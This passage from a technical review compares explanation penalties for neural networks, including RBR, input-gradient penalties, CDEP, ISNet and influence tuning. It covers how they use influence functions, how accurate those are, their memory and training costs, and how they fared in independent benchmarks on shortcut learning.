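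$$I(z, z_{\text{test}})^{\top} = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This is a list of numbers, one for each feature of the training example. A large number means that changing that feature in training would greatly affect the test prediction.

Koh and Liang used these scores to trace errors in a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misjudged many children in the test data. For one of these errors, each of the four children was at least 30 times as influential as any other patient, and the feature scores pointed to the variable that marks a patient as a child. The model's coefficients did not single out this variable, because 14 of the 127 features had larger ones.

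They also used the scores to choose tiny changes to the pixels of training images. They could reverse 335 of 591 correct test predictions, each by changing a single training image imperceptibly and retraining the last layer of an image network. The scores can therefore be used to find changes to the data that alter the trained network, at least when training affects only the last layer.

### What RBR keeps

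RBR has to score examples during training, when the test data are not available, so it omits the test gradient and starts from the effect on the parameters, $H^{-1}\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$. Shao and colleagues then replace $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix, which leaves only the mixed derivative. They reason that the inverse Hessian describes curvature, while they mainly want to know which changes to an example would alter the model most. The replacement also avoids inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the network has parameters.

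Their loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\big(A_{nd}\, I_{nd}\, G_{nd}\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_i\theta_i^2$$

where $A$ is the mask, $G$ is the input gradient of the summed log-probabilities, as in RRR, and

$$I_{nd} = \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 L(z_n, \theta)}{\partial x_{nd}\,\partial\theta_j}$$

Shao and colleagues refer to a "sum" of mixed derivatives but do not say what it runs over. The sum over parameters is an interpretation. It gives one number per feature, as the loss requires, and TensorFlow, which they used, computes it by default.

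The mixed derivative retains little of the influence function. A gradient descent step on one example changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the mixed derivative describes how that one step would differ if a feature had a different value. A full influence function describes how the outcome of training would differ, including how the loss on the other examples limits the change in the parameters.

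Koh and Liang tested the importance of the inverse Hessian on a classifier that distinguishes 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the classifier recognize a test image of a 7, and every image of a 1 appeared to hurt, although many of the 7s were actually harmful. They scored whole examples rather than features, but RBR also leaves out the inverse Hessian.

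The inverse Hessian also makes the score independent of how the parameters are scaled. If a weight $w_2$ is stored as $10v_2$, the predictions stay the same, but the derivatives with respect to $v_2$ are ten times as large, so this parameter counts ten times as much in RBR's sum. In the full formula, changes in the Hessian and the test gradient cancel this factor. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the output unchanged. RBR's penalty can therefore differ between two networks that make identical predictions.

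### The running unit

The unit from earlier sections, with weights $(1, -1)$ and input $(2, 1)$, has a value of 1. Treat this value as a logit, the raw score of a two-class classifier, for an example with label 1. The classifier then gives the correct class a probability $p$ of 0.73. The mixed derivative for feature $d$ and weight $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_d\,\partial w_j} = p(1-p)\,w_d\,x_j \;-\; (1-p)\,[d = j]$$

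where the bracket is 1 if $d$ and $j$ are equal and 0 otherwise.

| Feature | Derivative for $w_1$ | Derivative for $w_2$ | Sum | Input gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| $x_2$ | −0.39 | −0.47 | −0.86 | 0.46 | −0.40 |

If the mask marks $x_2$, the RBR penalty is $0.40^2 = 0.16$, compared with $0.46^2 = 0.21$ for the input-gradient penalty.

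Multiplying the mixed derivative by the input gradient keeps RBR from penalizing features that the network ignores. A feature with zero weight has zero input gradient, but its mixed derivative is still nonzero, because changing the feature would change the next update to its weight.

However, the penalty is also zero if the mixed derivatives cancel. With weights of about 0.6 and 0.4, the two derivatives for $x_2$ are 0.11 and −0.11, so RBR does not penalize $x_2$, although the prediction depends on it.

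The penalty also shrinks as the network becomes confident. Both terms of the mixed derivative contain the factor $1 - p$, which approaches zero when the network gives the correct answer with near certainty. In the next table, the unit's weights are multiplied by increasing amounts, so the unit depends increasingly on the masked feature $x_2$.

| Weights | Probability of correct class | Input-gradient penalty | RBR penalty |
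|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| (3, −3) | 0.95 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| (5, −5) | 0.993 | 24 | 0.28 |
| (8, −8) | 0.9997 | 64 | 0.004 |

This matters because a shortcut feature makes it easy for the model to become confident on the training examples. RBR should therefore work best when active from the start of training. The fading may also help explain why Friedrich and colleagues needed a $\lambda$ of 100,000 for RBR on both decoy datasets, compared with 10 and 100 for the input-gradient penalty.

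### The original RBR experiments

Shao and colleagues began with small artificial images from two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels have the same color and the three middle pixels in the top row have different colors. In the other class, neither rule holds, so either rule is enough to identify the class. When they penalized the pixels for one rule, the network's explanations moved to the pixels for the other. With the input-gradient penalty, some explanations covered only part of the remaining rule or missed it.

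On DecoyMNIST and a decoy version of the color images, an unpenalized network classified every training image correctly but did no better than guessing on the test images. RBR prevented this failure and needed fewer passes through the data than the input-gradient penalty.

They also report that RBR makes networks more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. They penalized every pixel, then attacked the networks with a standard method, but replaced the gradient it normally follows with the influence function. RBR trains networks to keep a closely related score small, so this attack may be unusually weak against them. An attack that follows the ordinary gradient would be a fairer test.

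The most informative experiments used photographs and a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. One task was to tell horses from dogs in PASCAL VOC, where some pictures have a source tag that happens to correlate with the class. The other was to tell healthy leaf tissue from tissue exposed to the fungus Cercospora. The network had learned to use the background for this task.

Shao and colleagues tested each network with the unwanted area replaced by random values, and again with everything else replaced instead. If a network ignores the unwanted area, its accuracy should stay the same in the first test and fall to 50% in the second.

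| Test images | No penalty | Input-gradient penalty | RBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, background randomized | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Plants, leaf randomized | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| PASCAL VOC, source tag randomized | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| PASCAL VOC, rest of image randomized | 74% | 65% | 76% |

The plant results favor RBR. Its network scored higher than the others when only the leaf was intact, at 62%, and hardly better than guessing when only the background was intact. But 62% is still low compared with the 82% that the unpenalized network scored on unaltered images. The RBR network may have learned little about the disease, or the random background may have disturbed its predictions.

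On PASCAL VOC, RBR had the highest accuracy when the source tag was randomized, three points above the input-gradient penalty. Shao and colleagues do not report variation between runs, so this lead may not be meaningful. When everything except the tag was randomized, RBR's network scored 76%, slightly more than the unpenalized network, so this test does not show that RBR made the network use the tag less. The input-gradient penalty did lower the score on this test, to 65%. Shao and colleagues instead compare the two tests within each network, and point out that only the unpenalized network did better with the tag than with the rest of the image.

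The masks are also a problem. Shao and colleagues allow a mask value of −1 for features that the network should use, and for these photographs they set everything outside the unwanted area to −1. But the loss squares each masked score, so −1 has the same effect as 1, and the formula as written penalizes the whole image. The published results do not show whether the code differed from the formula or the penalty did not target the unwanted area. Friedrich and colleagues used masks of only 0 and 1 in their comparison, where RBR lowered accuracy on skin lesions without patches.

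### Influence tuning

Like other penalties that use masks, RBR cannot target a shortcut that has no location in the input, such as lighting or the length of a text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that influence functions can reveal when a model relies on accidental similarities like these, because they link a prediction to the training examples that influenced it. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses this link to train language models, with a loss that constrains how training examples influence one another.

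They measure the influence between two examples by the cosine of the angle between their loss gradients:

$$I(z, z') = \frac{\nabla_\theta L(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z')}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z')\rVert}$$

A positive value means that a small training step on one example also reduces the loss on the other. Like RBR, this score omits the inverse Hessian. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients prevents a few examples with very large gradients from dominating.

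Training alternates between ordinary steps and influence steps. For an influence step, the software picks an example $z$ and two small groups with the same label. Group $A$ has the same value of the shortcut as $z$, and group $B$ has a different value. If the network ignores the shortcut, both groups should influence $z$ about equally, so the loss is

$$J = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(A_i, z) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(B_i, z)\Big)^2$$

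The method needs a label for the shortcut's value in each example it uses, but not the shortcut's location.

A result in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) helps explain why comparing the groups could work. If separate parameters handle the real features and the shortcut, the dot product of two examples' gradients is the sum of a part for the real features and a part for the shortcut. When the groups have similar real features on average, subtracting one group's average dot product from the other's leaves mainly the shortcut part. This is only a rough justification, because Han and Tsvetkov use cosines instead of dot products, and a real network can use the same parameters for both the real features and the shortcut.

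They tested the method with BERT on two datasets:

- In TextLen, the task is to tell short sentences from long ones. Each sentence starts with "Negative." or "Positive.", which matches the class in 90% of training sentences and half of test sentences.
- In MSGS, the task is to decide whether the main verb ends in "-ing". In 99.7% of training sentences, the answer also matches whether "the" comes before "a".

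The baseline is adversarial training, which is meant to remove information about the shortcut from the network's internal representation. The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Training | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary, no shortcut in training | 85.0% | – |

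The MSGS result is better evidence than the TextLen result that influence tuning can handle shortcuts with no specific location in the input. The shortcut in MSGS is the order of two words that can both appear in either class, whereas a mask could easily cover the added word in TextLen. Han and Tsvetkov did not compare their method with an explanation penalty on either dataset.

On TextLen, they also tracked the difference in influence between the two groups. Each round of influence steps reduced it to nearly zero, but it grew again during the ordinary steps that followed. It ended at 0.035, compared with 0.093 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.019 for a network trained without the added words.

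Embedding tuning is a simpler version that uses only the last-layer weights for the correct class. The loss gradient for these weights is $(p - 1)h$, where $h$ is BERT's internal representation of the text. The factor $p - 1$ is always negative, so it cancels in the cosine, and the influence score becomes the cosine between two representations. The loss then trains BERT to make texts with the same label equally similar, whether or not they share the shortcut. This worked about as well as full influence tuning, so the benefit may come mainly from comparing the groups rather than from estimating influence.

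Labeling the shortcut takes work, so Han and Tsvetkov also tried the methods with shortcut labels for only part of the training set. With 5% to 20% of the set labeled, both methods still did better than ordinary fine-tuning. Han and Tsvetkov say that both also beat adversarial training, but 5 of the 12 averages are below the adversarial score. The averages also leave out runs that failed to fit the training data.

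### How accurate influence estimates are

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. A deep network meets neither condition. Koh and Liang nevertheless found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes when they removed individual examples from the training set of a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters. They checked only the 100 most influential examples.

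In later tests on larger networks, Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining and concluded that the estimates were fragile. According to *IMU* (2025), they found that accuracy depended heavily on the network's depth, width, architecture and regularization.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the calculation and actual retraining:

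- The calculation starts from the trained parameters, while retraining usually starts from random ones and can reach a different solution.
- Practical methods add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, and this keeps the estimated parameters close to the original ones.
- Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, so retraining can change the network simply by continuing for longer.

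Errors in the mathematical approximation mattered much less. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions instead accurately predict the effect of removing an example while keeping the network's predictions close to their current values. They argue that this still helps find influential or mislabeled examples.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that influence estimates hold only for a limited number of training steps, because a small change to the training loss can make two training runs drift increasingly far apart. In experiments on text and images, they could still correct wrong predictions by taking a few training steps on influential examples.

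RBR replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. TracIn, an alternative to influence functions, also omits the inverse Hessian and instead adds up products of gradients from different points in training. RBR similarly applies its penalty throughout training, so TracIn is a precedent for its simplification. But Schioppa and colleagues show that this sum ignores how a change in one training step alters later steps.

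Calculating the inverse Hessian's effect more precisely can make influence estimates considerably more accurate. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of retraining. Their method reached about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged over several trained networks. For a convolutional network, the averaged version reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for an established approximation. They also found that good estimates depend on directions with low curvature, which the inverse Hessian weights most heavily. RBR uses the identity matrix instead, which weights all directions equally and so discards this information.

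Work from 2025 and 2026 has not fully settled the dispute over reliability. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) cites evidence that much of the apparent error comes from randomness in retraining. It also reports that estimates of the effect of removing groups of examples can rank the groups well but be far off in absolute size. *Distill on a Diet* (2026) says that faster approximations have not closed the gap between estimated and true influence, but describes a newer formulation as accurate and stable. This formulation relies on solutions where the validation loss is flat, and needs only a diagonal approximation of the curvature. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points out that neural networks' Hessians are not invertible, and uses a Bayesian version of influence instead. It also cites studies in which influence reflected shared reasoning steps or shared internal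 circuits, not just superficial similarity between examples.

The usual influence formula can also fail when training is subject to strict limits. Wang, Rockafellar and Ban (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning*, give an example with two parameters whose squares may add up to at most 0.5. Training on three data points gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. The usual formula predicts that removing one point will move the parameters to $(0.75, 0.5)$, which breaks the limit. The correct answer is about $(0.63, 0.32)$. Wang et al. propose a version of the formula that takes the limits into account. Explanation penalties are not strict limits, so the usual formula can still apply, but its gradients and Hessian must include the penalty.

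### Later uses in training

RBR appears to have had few direct successors. More recent training methods mostly use influence to decide which examples or parameters to work on:

- *IMU* uses it to make a network forget chosen training data, and estimates influence only in the final classifier to avoid inverting the Hessian of the whole network.
- *Targeted Fine-Tuning of DNN-Based Receivers via Influence Functions* (2025) uses it to guide the fine-tuning of neural networks that decode radio signals.
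- *Distill on a Diet* considers it as a way to select data for training a small network to imitate a larger one.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* has a goal closer to RBR's, since it aims to reduce reliance on shortcuts, but it changes the dataset instead of penalizing the influence of marked features.

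## Memory, training time and stability compared

RBR takes a lot of time and memory because its score contains second derivatives, but every explanation penalty in this comparison slows training and increases memory use. In an ordinary training step, the software stores each layer's activations from the forward pass because the backward pass uses them to calculate how each weight should change. A penalty based on CD, LRP or gradients adds at least one more pass through the network, and the software must store that pass's intermediate values too, because training has to calculate how each weight affects the explanation.

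### A count for one small network

The network that Rieger and colleagues trained on DecoyMNIST has two convolutional layers with 20 and 50 channels, each followed by max-pooling, and then fully connected layers of 256 and 10 units. Including the 784 input pixels, one forward pass involves about 19,450 values per image, or 5 MB for a batch of 64 images at four bytes per value. The next table uses this amount as its unit to estimate each penalty's memory use with one masked area per image.

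| Training | Values the software keeps | Memory, ordinary = 1 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Forward pass | 1 | 5 MB |
| Input-gradient penalty | Forward pass, backward pass to the pixels | 2 | 10 MB |
| CDEP | Forward pass, $\beta$, $\gamma$ | 3 | 15 MB |
| Selective or Stochastic ISNet | Forward pass, one relevance pass | 2 | 10 MB |
| Dual ISNet | Forward pass, two relevance passes | 3 | 15 MB |
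| Original ISNet, ten classes | Forward pass, ten relevance passes | 11 | 55 MB |
| RBR | Forward pass and four further sets of values | 5 | 25 MB |

RBR produces its four further sets of values in three steps. First, a backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which produces one set. Differentiating that gradient with respect to the pixels then sends a signal back through the forward pass and the first backward pass, which produces two more. Another backward pass produces the fourth set while computing the input gradient that RBR multiplies by the result.

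The count leaves out the weights, optimizer state and temporary arrays. Implementations can also save memory. For example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to the ordinary activations, so CDEP could skip the separate forward pass and need only 2 units. Scoring a second group at the same time would add 2 more units.

The penalties also differ in how many times training has to differentiate. A CD score contains no derivatives, so training with it needs only one ordinary backward pass. The input gradient is a first derivative, and adjusting the weights to shrink it takes a second. RBR's score contains a second derivative, so training needs a third. The LRP rules contain no derivatives, but a relevance pass has the same structure as a backward pass, so training through it takes about as much computation as double backpropagation.

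### What CDEP needs in practice

Rieger and colleagues write that CDEP needs only a small constant amount of memory more than ordinary training, while even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles it. Their own measurements on DecoyMNIST, with batches of 64 on one graphics processor (GPU), do not support this:

| Measurement | No penalty | CDEP | Input-gradient penalty | Expected gradients |
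|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest GPU memory use | 0.027 GB | 0.068 GB | 0.046 GB | 0.046 GB |
| Time per epoch | 4.7 s | 17.1 s | 11.2 s | 17.8 s |

CDEP took 2.5 times as much memory as ordinary training, an increase of 41 MB, and the input-gradient penalty took 1.7 times as much, an increase of 19 MB. The ratio of these increases, about two to one, agrees with the count, but both are about four times as large as the count predicts. Temporary arrays probably account for part of the excess.

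The extra memory also grows with batch size, because $\beta$ and $\gamma$ contain a value for every activation of every image in the batch. Rieger and colleagues expect the ratios to change with larger batches, as fixed memory use becomes a smaller share of the total. By the count of stored values, larger batches would move CDEP's ratio toward 3, whereas a constant amount of extra memory would move it toward 1.

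CDEP was also slower than the input-gradient penalty in this test, but it was faster in a later test by Friedrich and colleagues, which used the same two convolutional layers with batches of 256. Training for 50 epochs took 96 seconds without a penalty, 451 with CDEP and 492 with the input-gradient penalty. However, they report that CDEP needed the most GPU capacity of the six methods they compared.

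### Freezing the early layers

CDEP needs few computing resources when the early layers of a network are frozen (training leaves their weights unchanged). Rieger and colleagues froze all the convolutional layers in their skin-lesion experiment.

CD works forward from the pixels, so the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that leave the frozen layers are the same in every epoch. The software can calculate them once for each image and save them. The TensorFlow reimplementation, *Deep Explanation Penalization (CDEP)*, does this in a separate script that users run before training. Each training step then involves only the last few layers.

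A gradient penalty requires backpropagation through the whole network, including the frozen layers, at every training step. This is because the gradient at a pixel depends on the weights in the last layers and changes whenever they do. The ISNet and RBR penalties have the same requirement because they also score individual pixels.

For a 224 by 224 pixel picture, the convolutional and pooling layers of VGG16 produce about 15 million values, but only 25,088 of them enter the fully connected layers. By the same kind of count as before, CDEP would keep about 100,000 values per picture during training, while the input-gradient penalty would keep about 30 million. Saving $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for all 21,654 skin pictures would take about 4 GB of storage.

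Rieger and colleagues give no measurements for frozen networks, but their experience with the skin images fits this estimate. Memory limited their use of the input-gradient penalty, and expected gradients were too slow and needed too much memory to run at all. Their claim that CDEP is often orders of magnitude more efficient than gradient methods is therefore plausible for frozen networks, but their DecoyMNIST figures contradict it when the whole network is trained.

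The frozen early layers still detect the patch, so only the last layers can learn to ignore it. Using saved values also rules out the usual random crops and rotations of training pictures, unless the software saves a separate set of values for each altered version.

### Gradient penalties and RBR on larger networks

Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, measured the training speed and memory use of the input-gradient penalty and RBR on three common image networks. They also proposed TAP, a penalty that uses less time and memory. It shrinks the mask to fit several convolutional layers and penalizes the activations under the mask. The table gives training steps per second and memory for batches of 16 images.

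| Training | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.1 steps/s, 4.4 GB | 38.5 steps/s, 2.5 GB | 11.6 steps/s, 4.4 GB |
| Input-gradient penalty | 2.6 steps/s, 9.7 GB | 12.5 steps/s, 3.2 GB | 3.0 steps/s, 9.2 GB |
| RBR | 1.7 steps/s, 8.6 GB | 7.3 steps/s, 4.0 GB | Out of memory |
| TAP | 11.8 steps/s, 4.4 GB | 36.7 steps/s, 2.5 GB | 12.0 steps/s, 4.5 GB |

The input-gradient penalty made training 3.1 to 4.7 times slower, compared with the factor of about 2.5 expected from Etmann's count of layer operations. It roughly doubled memory use on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, as estimated, but increased it by only 28% on ResNet-18.

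On the two networks where RBR ran, it used at most twice as much memory as ordinary training, far below the estimated factor of 5. On VGG-16, it used less than the input-gradient penalty. These totals include the weights and other fixed memory use, and the software may discard some values early, so the estimate is a poor guide to RBR's memory use here. RBR ran out of memory on DenseNet-121, although ordinary training needs no more memory there than on VGG-16.

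TAP adds almost no overhead because the forward pass has already computed the activations it penalizes. However, it penalizes all activity under the mask, including activity that later layers don't use.

Shao and colleagues had reported a much smaller increase in training time for RBR. On DecoyMNIST, training took 9 minutes with RBR and 7 with the input-gradient penalty. They used ordinary processors and a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units and fewer than 8,000 weights in total. In such a small network, fixed overhead such as loading the data can take up much of the training time and hide the time added by computing the extra derivatives.

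On the larger network tested by Friedrich and colleagues, 50 epochs with RBR took 1,009 seconds on DecoyMNIST and 1,205 on the fashion version. That is 2.1 and 2.5 times as long as with the input-gradient penalty, and 10.5 and 12.7 times as long as ordinary training. They call RBR infeasible for larger image datasets, although they trained a VGG16 with it on about 21,000 skin images. Total training time also depends on how many epochs each penalty needs, and Shao and colleagues found that RBR needed fewer.

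### ISNet training time by number of classes

For their three-class X-ray task, Bassi and colleagues report training times of 240 seconds per epoch for an ordinary DenseNet121, 900 with the input-gradient penalty and 1,300 for the original ISNet. Training with the input-gradient penalty therefore took 3.8 times as long as ordinary training, close to the 3.9 times that Zhang and colleagues measured on the same architecture.

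Bassi and colleagues then varied the number of classes from 1 to 1,000, using 13,932 images and a GPU memory limit of 10 GB. The faster variants took the same time regardless of the number of classes. In the next table, the original ISNet's times per epoch and the totals for the ordinary network and the Dual ISNet are calculated from the other published figures.

| Network | Time per epoch | Time for 200 epochs |
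|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DenseNet121 | 0.5 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Selective or Stochastic ISNet | 5 minutes | 16 hours |
| Dual ISNet | 13 minutes | 43 hours |
| Original ISNet, 2 classes | 8 minutes | 26 hours |
| Original ISNet, 10 classes | 30 minutes | 100 hours |
| Original ISNet, 1,000 classes | 53 hours | 440 days |

Adding LRP Deep Supervision, which also penalizes heatmaps at hidden layers, roughly doubled the training times of the faster variants, to between 9 and 26 minutes per epoch.

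The original ISNet slows down as classes are added, because of memory as well as computation. With few classes, the software makes all of an image's heatmaps in parallel, but more classes force it to use smaller batches. At about ten classes, only one image fits in memory, and beyond that the software makes the heatmaps one after another.

This also gives a rough check on the count. If two images no longer fitted in 10 GB, each needed more than 5 GB. Zhang and colleagues measured less than 0.3 GB per image for ordinary training on this architecture, and 11 times that is only about 3 GB. So a relevance pass seems to need more memory than one forward pass, probably because the LRP Block recalculates each layer's output and keeps several intermediate results.

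The two timing tests give different estimates of how much an ISNet slows training. At three classes, the original ISNet was 5.4 times slower than an ordinary network in the first test. In the second, it took about as long as the Dual ISNet, which was 26 times slower than the ordinary network. The ordinary network processed about four times as many images per second in the second test, which increased the ISNet's relative slowdown. Larger batches or faster arithmetic may explain the ordinary network's higher speed.

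After training, an ISNet based on DenseNet121 classified 353 images per second, compared with 207 for the pipeline with a separate U-Net. An ISNet may therefore use less computation overall in a project that will classify millions of images, even though it trains more slowly.

### Why lambda varies so much

Researchers usually need many training runs to find a suitable $\lambda$, so the total compute is greater than that of a single run. The next table gives the $\lambda$ values that Shao and colleagues used.

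| Experiment | Input-gradient penalty | RBR |
|---|---|---|
| Color images, all pixels penalized | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| Color images, one rule penalized | 0.1 | 10 |
| Color images with a decoy | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| DecoyMNIST | 10 | 0.001 |
| MNIST, all pixels penalized | 1,000 | $10^{8}$ |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | 1 | $10^{7}$ |
| Plant photographs | 0.001 | $10^{-4}$ |

RBR's values span 17 powers of ten, compared with 7 for the input-gradient penalty. A value that works in one experiment doesn't indicate what will work in the next, even on the same dataset. On DecoyMNIST, Friedrich and colleagues used 100,000 for RBR with a different network, 100 million times the value in the table.

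RBR's penalty depends heavily on the scale of its inputs. Suppose a network begins by dividing pixel values between 0 and 255 by 255. If the penalty uses derivatives with respect to the original pixels instead of the rescaled ones, each derivative is 255 times smaller, although the network and its predictions are the same. The input-gradient penalty squares one such derivative, so it shrinks by a factor of $255^2$, or about 65,000. RBR squares the product of two, so its penalty shrinks by a factor of $255^4$, or about 4 billion. The penalty weight $\lambda$ would have to rise by the same factor to compensate.

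RBR's published loss also averages the prediction error over examples but sums the penalty, so the right $\lambda$ depends on the batch size.

The ISNet loss avoids most of this by dividing each heatmap by the average relevance of the foreground. In the *Faster ISNet* experiments, the weight $P$ ranged only from 0.7 to 0.95, equivalent to a $\lambda$ between 2.3 and 19. But the ISNet has other settings to choose, including how strongly the loss concentrates on the most relevant background pixels.

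Choosing $\lambda$ or $P$ also requires images without the shortcut. Bassi and colleagues add an artificial shortcut to the training images, leave it out of a copy of the validation images, and look for settings that do well on that copy. This works even if all the available images contain the real shortcut, but it assumes that settings suited to the artificial shortcut also suit the real one. Friedrich and colleagues instead chose the $\lambda$ values for their decoy datasets by test accuracy, so their results on those datasets may be slightly optimistic for every penalty they tuned.

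### Exploding losses

Friedrich and colleagues needed a $\lambda$ of a million for CDEP because its penalty was otherwise too small to have much effect. Such large values make training unstable, since small changes in the explanation between batches become large changes in the loss. Some of their runs with CDEP, RBR and HINT failed completely, while the input-gradient penalty was the most stable over the range they tried. They also had trouble adding a penalty to a network that already relied on the shortcut, because the penalty and the prediction error then differed greatly in size.

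Capping the penalty at a maximum value, mainly for RBR and the GradCAM penalty, prevented exploding gradients and allowed a large $\lambda$. With a simple cap, however, the penalty is constant above the maximum, so its gradient is zero and the batches that rely most on the shortcut receive no correction.

Bassi and colleagues limit the gradient's length to 1. The software scales any longer gradient down to that length without changing its direction, so the penalty still influences the update. The epsilon rule also makes ISNet training more stable.

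### Which networks each penalty supports

The input-gradient penalty is the easiest to apply to a new network, because standard software can differentiate twice. RBR doesn't need special rules for each layer either, but it requires one more derivative. For their smaller networks, Shao and colleagues used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that has derivatives of every order. Their photograph experiments used VGG-16, whose ReLUs lack this property.

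CDEP needs a decomposition rule for every type of layer. According to the instructions for the official code, *deep explanation penalization*, the CD implementation does not work for all networks, and users may have to write a function that goes through the layers one by one. Hsu and colleagues developed rules for transformers but did not use them in a penalty.

In practice, even LRP-Flex covers only ReLU networks, although Bassi and colleagues state in the original ISNet paper that ISNet suits virtually any classification network.

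The final table summarizes these comparisons. The memory column repeats the estimates from the small network, and the time column gives the range of measured slowdowns, excluding the test by Shao and colleagues because it lacks a measured time for ordinary training.

| Penalty | Memory, ordinary = 1 (estimate) | Training time, ordinary = 1 (measured) | What it can target | Supported networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
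| Input gradient (RRR) | 2 | 2.4 to 5.1 | Single features | Any network that software can differentiate twice |
| CDEP | 3, but very little in total with frozen early layers | 3.6 to 4.7 | Single features and groups; interactions in principle | LSTMs and convolutional networks, with a rule for each layer type |
| Original ISNet | 1 plus the number of classes | 5.4 to about 26 with three classes | Masked image regions, usually the whole background | ReLU networks, through LRP-Flex |
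| Selective and Stochastic ISNet | 2 | 10 | Same as the original ISNet | ReLU networks, through LRP-Flex |
| Dual ISNet | 3 | 26 | Same as the original ISNet | DenseNet, VGG, ResNet and simple sequential networks |
| RBR | 5 | 5.3 to 12.7 | Single features | Differentiable networks, if memory allows |

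## Independent comparisons of the penalties

Researchers who propose a penalty usually choose the datasets, settings and competing methods for its first test, so comparisons by other groups are a useful check. Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods, including CDEP, RBR and the input-gradient penalty. Heo and colleagues compared CDEP and the input-gradient penalty with methods that alter the masked pixels during training. Neither group tested an ISNet. Three of the four researchers who compared the six methods had helped develop RBR, and some of the four had worked on the GradCAM penalty and the counterexample method. Their comparison is therefore more independent for CDEP than for RBR.

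### Decoy squares on digits and clothing

Friedrich and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on DecoyMNIST and its Fashion-MNIST version for 50 epochs, with each penalty active from the start. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. The first row is for a network trained on images without the decoy squares.

| Method | Digits, test | Clothing, training | Clothing, test |
|---|---|---|---|
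| No squares in the data | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| No penalty | 78.9% | 99.5% | 58.3% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.4% |
| GradCAM penalty | 97.4% | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 89.8% | 76.7% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 96.6% | 87.6% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 99.0% | 58.2% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 99.1% | 87.7% |

All six methods worked on the digits, with scores within 2.5 points of each other. They differed more on the clothing images, where the input-gradient penalty, the oldest and simplest of the penalties, restored all 31 points of lost accuracy. RBR came within two points of that, and CDEP restored only 18 points.

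CDEP's training accuracy on clothing was also low, at 89.8%, compared with 98.7% for a network trained without squares. Its shortfall may therefore come partly from learning the clothing less well, not only from continuing to use the squares. HINT, which only rewards attention to the right region, made no difference on the clothing images.

The counterexample method changes only the training images and adds no term to the loss, yet it did better than CDEP on both datasets.

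### Where the explanations point after training

Friedrich and colleagues also calculated wrong-reason scores for the squares. To decide which pixels an explanation marks as important, they discard negative attributions, scale the rest to between 0 and 1, and apply a threshold, which can be the average over all the test heatmaps. The next table gives the percentage of the square marked as important.

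| Method | Digits: gradient | Digits: GradCAM | Digits: LIME | Clothing: gradient | Clothing: GradCAM | Clothing: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| GradCAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| RBR | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 |
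| HINT | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

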